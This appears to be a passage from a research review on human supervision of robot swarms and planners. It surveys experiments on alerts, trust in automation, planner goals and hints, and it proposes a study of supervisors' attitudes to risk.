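Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, counted lost robots directly. They asked 31 people, mostly students, to guide 20 simulated robots to a target. The robots could not detect the hazards in their way, but the participants received warnings on a tablet. They could mark dangerous areas for the robots to avoid, or swipe across the screen to push nearby robots in one direction. Each person completed six five-minute tasks, two with each type of hazard:

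| Hazard | Median number of robots lost | Median distance from the target to the centre of the surviving group |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered, such as falling rocks | 3.5 | 5.8 m |
| Moving, such as an enemy patrol | 7.0 | 6.0 m |
| Spreading, such as a fire | 4.5 | 16.7 m |

Participants did worst on distance from the target when hazards spread, but lost the most robots when hazards moved. The distance measure includes only robots still working at the end, so losing a straggler could improve the result. Across all the tasks, participants brought at least one robot within 12 metres of the target 98% of the time, but kept all 20 robots working only 7% of the time. A search team might accept those losses if it had plenty of cheap robots, but not if it had borrowed them.

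Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude that their interface helped to limit losses, but they had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many robots would have been lost with a different interface or with no person involved. The participants also steered the robots instead of assigning tasks to them. Only the participants, not the robots, knew about the hazards, so a comparison with unsupervised robots would mostly have measured the value of that information.

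### Alerts and the supervisor's attention

In the 2024 experiment by Al-Hussaini and colleagues, the software improved both supervisors' decisions and mission performance without much training. The abstract does not give the number of participants or the size of the improvement. It also does not specify whether "mission performance" included lost robots or victims reached, so the result is evidence of better decisions but not yet of safer missions.

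Participants who trusted automation more performed better with alerts, and those who were highly agreeable or conscientious benefited most. This makes it harder to infer a supervisor's attitude to risk from her response to a warning. An agreeable supervisor might cancel a dangerous order because of the warning, while a less agreeable one with the same attitude to risk might let it stand. The results also suggest that the people who gain most from good alerts could be the most vulnerable to bad ones, although the abstract does not mention a test of this.

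In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) found that the value of alerts depended on how many robots a person was watching. They analysed results from 21 novices, mostly students, who monitored three or six simulated robots for two and a half minutes at a time, with and without alerts. Every five seconds, a robot began to leave its planned path. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped completely, unless the participant had already redirected it.

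With six robots, warnings reduced the median number of complete stops from two to zero and shortened the average reaction time by about 2.1 seconds. With three robots, warnings shortened the average reaction time by about a second but did not significantly change the number of stops, apparently because people could notice most problems by themselves.

This experiment also shows that safety can change with little effect on the score. Each robot earned ten points for every second on its path, five for every second off it and none while stopped. With six robots, warnings raised the average score by about 172 points, which is less than 2% of the maximum of 9,000. Judged by score alone, the warnings barely helped, but they would have been extremely valuable if every complete stop had meant a robot lost in a fire.

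However, more than half of the participants said that when warnings were available, they used the map mainly to steer robots back to their paths and no longer to monitor them. One reported losing sight of the other robots while dealing with each warning in turn. Bahodi and colleagues did not measure how well people understood the overall situation, so the evidence that warnings weakened this understanding comes from interviews. But the concern is reasonable, because a supervisor who watches a list of alerts could miss a fire moving towards two robots that are both still on their planned paths.

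Faster reactions also do not guarantee a better rescue, as Chien and colleagues found in their 2011 experiment with alarms. The warnings in that experiment and in Bahodi and colleagues' experiment concerned problems that had already begun, so neither tested forecasts like those of Al-Hussaini and colleagues.

### Robots that choose when to ask

If too many alerts distract the supervisor, a robot could learn to ask for help only when she is likely to be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained software to decide when a robot exploring tunnel-like places should ask. They used 134 simulated missions and a model of how novices and experts intervene, based on an earlier study with 27 people. They then tested the software in simulation and with people supervising a physical robot. They report that it made exploration more efficient, reduced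 unnecessary alerts and supported novices better, without making experts perform worse.

These are gains in efficiency, and the way the researchers trained the software explains why they may not be gains in safety. At each step, the robot earns 1 point if it explores new ground and loses 1 if it does not. If it asks for help and the person's intervention leads to progress, it instead earns:

r = 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the increase in explored area.

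A very small increase is worth about 6 points and a large one almost 11. If a request brings help but no progress, the robot loses 1 point. If nobody responds, the robot gains 1 point when it was truly stuck and loses 1 when it managed without help.

This formula has no penalty for danger itself, and losing the robot matters only because it can no longer explore. The formula therefore strongly favours a call for help when a robot is stuck behind a harmless pile of debris, but barely favours one when a robot is making good progress under an unstable roof. A designer could add a penalty for damage, but weighing it against the value of exploring new ground would require the same judgement about risk that a supervisor makes when she chooses an alert threshold.

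### Ignoring good alarms and following bad ones

An alert can prevent a loss only if the supervisor responds to it sensibly. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) tested how well people do this, though with a factory inspection task and not with robots. Eighty students in Tel Aviv judged whether products were faulty from the length of bars in pictures. The researchers set the difficulty so that an unaided person should be right about 80% of the time. Half of the students had help from a system that was right 90% of the time, and the other half from one that was right 70% of the time. Within each half, only some students learned after every decision whether it was correct.

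Students with the better system did not rely on it enough. They were about as confident in their own judgement as they were in the system, even though it was more accurate than they were. Feedback increased both their trust and their accuracy. Many students with the worse system used its advice when they should have ignored it, and feedback did not stop them. The researchers suggest that people may treat such a system as a teammate and share the work with it, without a clear idea of who is responsible for the decision.

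Good alarms would probably be even harder to trust in a dangerous mission. Half of the products in the experiment were faulty, so 90% of the better system's alarms were true. In the earlier example, few orders would fail, so only about a third of the 140 alerts would be true.

The supervisor would also get less feedback. If she changes a robot's orders because of an alert, she never finds out whether the original orders would have failed. She finds out only when she ignores the alert. Suppose she ignores 70 of the 140 alerts at random. About 47 of those will be false and 23 true, so she will mostly learn from experience that ignoring alerts is safe. Acting on the other 70 may have saved about 22 robots, but she will have no record of that.

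Simulator training could correct this imbalance, because after a supervisor changes the orders, an instructor can run the original ones and show her what would have happened. This helps only if the simulator is accurate. An inaccurate one could teach her to follow a poor system, as people in the inspection experiment did even when feedback showed they were wrong.

### Changing a planner's goals during a mission

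Supervisors can also influence a mission by changing the planner's objectives. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues asked 30 students and researchers to supervise four simulated vehicles, three for searching and one armed aircraft. The vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones when orders allowed it. Each person completed two 20-minute missions, one with fixed orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes.

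Three groups of ten participants each used a different interface. The first group worked with fixed planner goals. The second could select one of five goals at a time: covering ground, carrying out requested searches, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The third could select any combination of the five. The planner gave each selected goal a weight of 1 and each unselected goal a weight of 0.05, except destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected.

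The groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance. People who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other groups and rated their own performance and confidence higher. Satisfaction cannot stand in for safety, since these higher ratings did not come with measurably better results. However, with only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance.

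The group limited to one goal at a time found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching was the priority. But three of its members, and nobody in the other groups, destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when their orders forbade it. If the interface had made no difference, all three would come from the same group about 9% of the time, so this result is suggestive but not conclusive. Clare and colleagues point out that this group had more chances to make a mistake, because its members changed the planner's goals an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for people who could combine goals.

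The violations are the experiment's closest measure of safety, and they cast doubt on human approval as a safeguard. The planner could not schedule an attack until the supervisor selected that goal, and the aircraft could not fire until the supervisor approved the launch. The three participants got past both checks because each check relied on the same person remembering the same order. An independent check, such as a commander's lock on the weapon, would not have depended on the supervisor's memory.

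None of the five goals concerned danger to the vehicles, so participants could change the mission's priorities but not how much risk the planner accepted. An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues describe, came closer to testing the effect of changing that risk. Six people planned missions for several drones against targets with known values and risks. With some of the interfaces, they could change how much weight the planner gave to five factors, including risk, but their instructions encouraged them to maximise the value of the targets and minimise mission time.

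The plans that scored best on value and time came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. In discussions afterwards, participants said they had set their own tolerances for risk and considered other factors too. Some of the lower-scoring plans may therefore have been safer, but the score did not measure risk. With six participants, the study cannot settle whether people balanced value and risk well, but it suggests that supervisors will apply their own attitudes to risk even when their instructions emphasise something else.

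### Simple hints to a planner

A supervisor may also help by telling the planner something that is obvious to a person but slow to calculate. *Fast Task-Sequence Allocation for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Petersen, Kleiner and von Stryk, 2013) gives the example of two drones that must visit several places in two rooms. A person can see that each drone should take one room. A planner that looks only a few tasks ahead sends both drones through one room and then the other. If it looks at least five tasks ahead, it finds the better plan but takes more than seven minutes. When the researchers told it to start one drone in the second room, it needed less than 90 seconds.

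They also simulated a wheeled robot, a tracked robot and a drone in a larger rescue arena. This time the hint was to give the drone an early task on the far side, which the other robots could reach only with difficulty or not at all. In some tests, one or two tasks had time limits like those for bringing supplies to victims:

| Tasks with time limits | Tasks planned ahead | Mission time without hint | Mission time with hint | Planning time without hint | Planning time with hint |
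|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1160.4 | 855.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| None | 4 | 826.2 | 843.6 | 159.8 | 57.7 |
| One | 2 | 982.8 | 1009.4 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Two | 2 | 1096.2 | 962.6 | 45.3 | 11.8 |

The hint reduced the mission time by 26% in the first test and 12% in the last, but made the other two missions slightly longer. Petersen and colleagues describe the first improvement as 35%, which is roughly how much longer the mission took without the hint. Planning became faster in every test except the first, where it was already almost instant.

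If both times are in seconds and the robots wait while the software plans, the simplest planner with a hint is quickest overall, at about 856 seconds. The planner that looks four tasks ahead without a hint takes 986 seconds. The two-minute difference could matter to someone waiting for water or first aid. But the published comparison does not include how many of the victims' time limits each plan met, which would be a better measure of safety than total mission time.

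Flying real drones revealed a safety benefit that the researchers had not planned to test. Wind from one drone disturbed another flying close to it, so sending them to separate rooms also reduced the risk of collision. The planner had no information about this danger, but a supervisor who had seen it could use the same kind of hint to keep the drones apart.

The researchers, rather than human participants, chose the hints and entered them before each mission, partly to prevent differences in human performance from affecting the results. The experiment therefore shows what a good hint can do, but not how often a tired supervisor would give a bad one. Petersen and colleagues warn that a strict instruction, such as an impossible deadline, can leave the planner with no solution. They consider it safer to treat a supervisor's instructions as preferences that the planner can override, although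 the planner might then send a robot somewhere the supervisor had asked it to avoid.

### How to test the effect of a supervisor's attitude

No published experiment seems to have compared missions planned with and without supervisors' measured attitudes to risk and counted how many robots returned or how many people the team reached. The simulated search by Jiang and Wang came close, but it put no robots in danger. An experiment that filled this gap would need several groups of supervisors, all with the same missions, robots and estimates of danger:

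| Source of the attitude to risk | Reason for including the group |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own measured attitude, used by the planner | To test the proposal itself |
| Another participant's measured attitude, chosen at random | To find out whether it matters that the attitude is her own |
| One limit for everyone, set by the organisation | To find out whether a shared limit works as well |
| The supervisor's live decisions, aided by alerts | To compare a planner with human judgement |
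| A risk-neutral planner with no supervisor | To find out what supervision adds |

Matching the plan to each supervisor's attitude to risk cannot make missions safer on average if the supervisors do nothing after the planning stage. Suppose half of the participants are cautious enough to prefer Plan A and the other half prefer Plan B. If the planner follows each person's own attitude, half of the missions will use each plan, and the average loss will be 0.225 robots. If researchers shuffle the attitudes at random so that the planner follows someone else's, half of the missions will still use each plan, and the average loss will be the same.

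Matching could still help by changing how a supervisor acts on the plan. She might approve a plan more quickly if it suits her, or be less likely to recall a robot halfway through its task. To measure this, the researchers would have to let supervisors override the planner, and record each override and what happened to the robots. The effect on losses could be small. If half of the shuffled plans did not suit their supervisors, 40% of those supervisors ordered a late change, and each change carried a 5% chance of losing a messenger robot, the shuffled group would lose on average only 0.01 more robots per mission.

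The effect of a supervisor's knowledge could also be mistaken for the effect of her attitude to risk. Researchers could separate the two by giving her, in some missions only, a clue that the planner lacks, such as tapping heard from one room. If supervised teams did better only in those missions, the benefit would come from her information rather than her attitude. Measuring her trust in automation beforehand would also help, given the differences that Al-Hussaini and colleagues found.

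Researchers would need to report robots lost and people reached separately, because a group of cautious supervisors will usually lose fewer robots by attempting less. To show that one method is better, and not just more cautious, they could adjust the planners until each group lost the same number of robots on average, then compare how many people each group reached before a deadline.

The way researchers pay participants could distort the results. Clare and colleagues offered a $100 gift card to the person with the best performance. Such a prize can reward gambling, because a bad result and a mediocre one both win nothing. The inspection experiment mostly avoided this problem by making each point a lottery ticket, so every extra point improved a participant's chance of winning. A rescue experiment could do the same, adding points for each person reached and deducting points for each robot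 lost.

Researchers who relied on counting breakdowns would also need far more missions than the studies above had. If using a supervisor's attitude changed the plan from Plan B to Plan A in one mission out of five, the chance of losing at least one robot would fall from 33.5% to 28.75%. Researchers would need about 1,500 missions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, whereas Clare and colleagues had 60 in total.

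In a simulator, researchers could run each supervisor's chosen plan thousands of times and calculate its average losses, so that one chance breakdown would have little effect on the comparison. They could not repeat a field trial that often, but they could count near misses, such as falls from which a robot recovers, because these happen more often than losses. They would first have to check that plans with more near misses also lose more robots.
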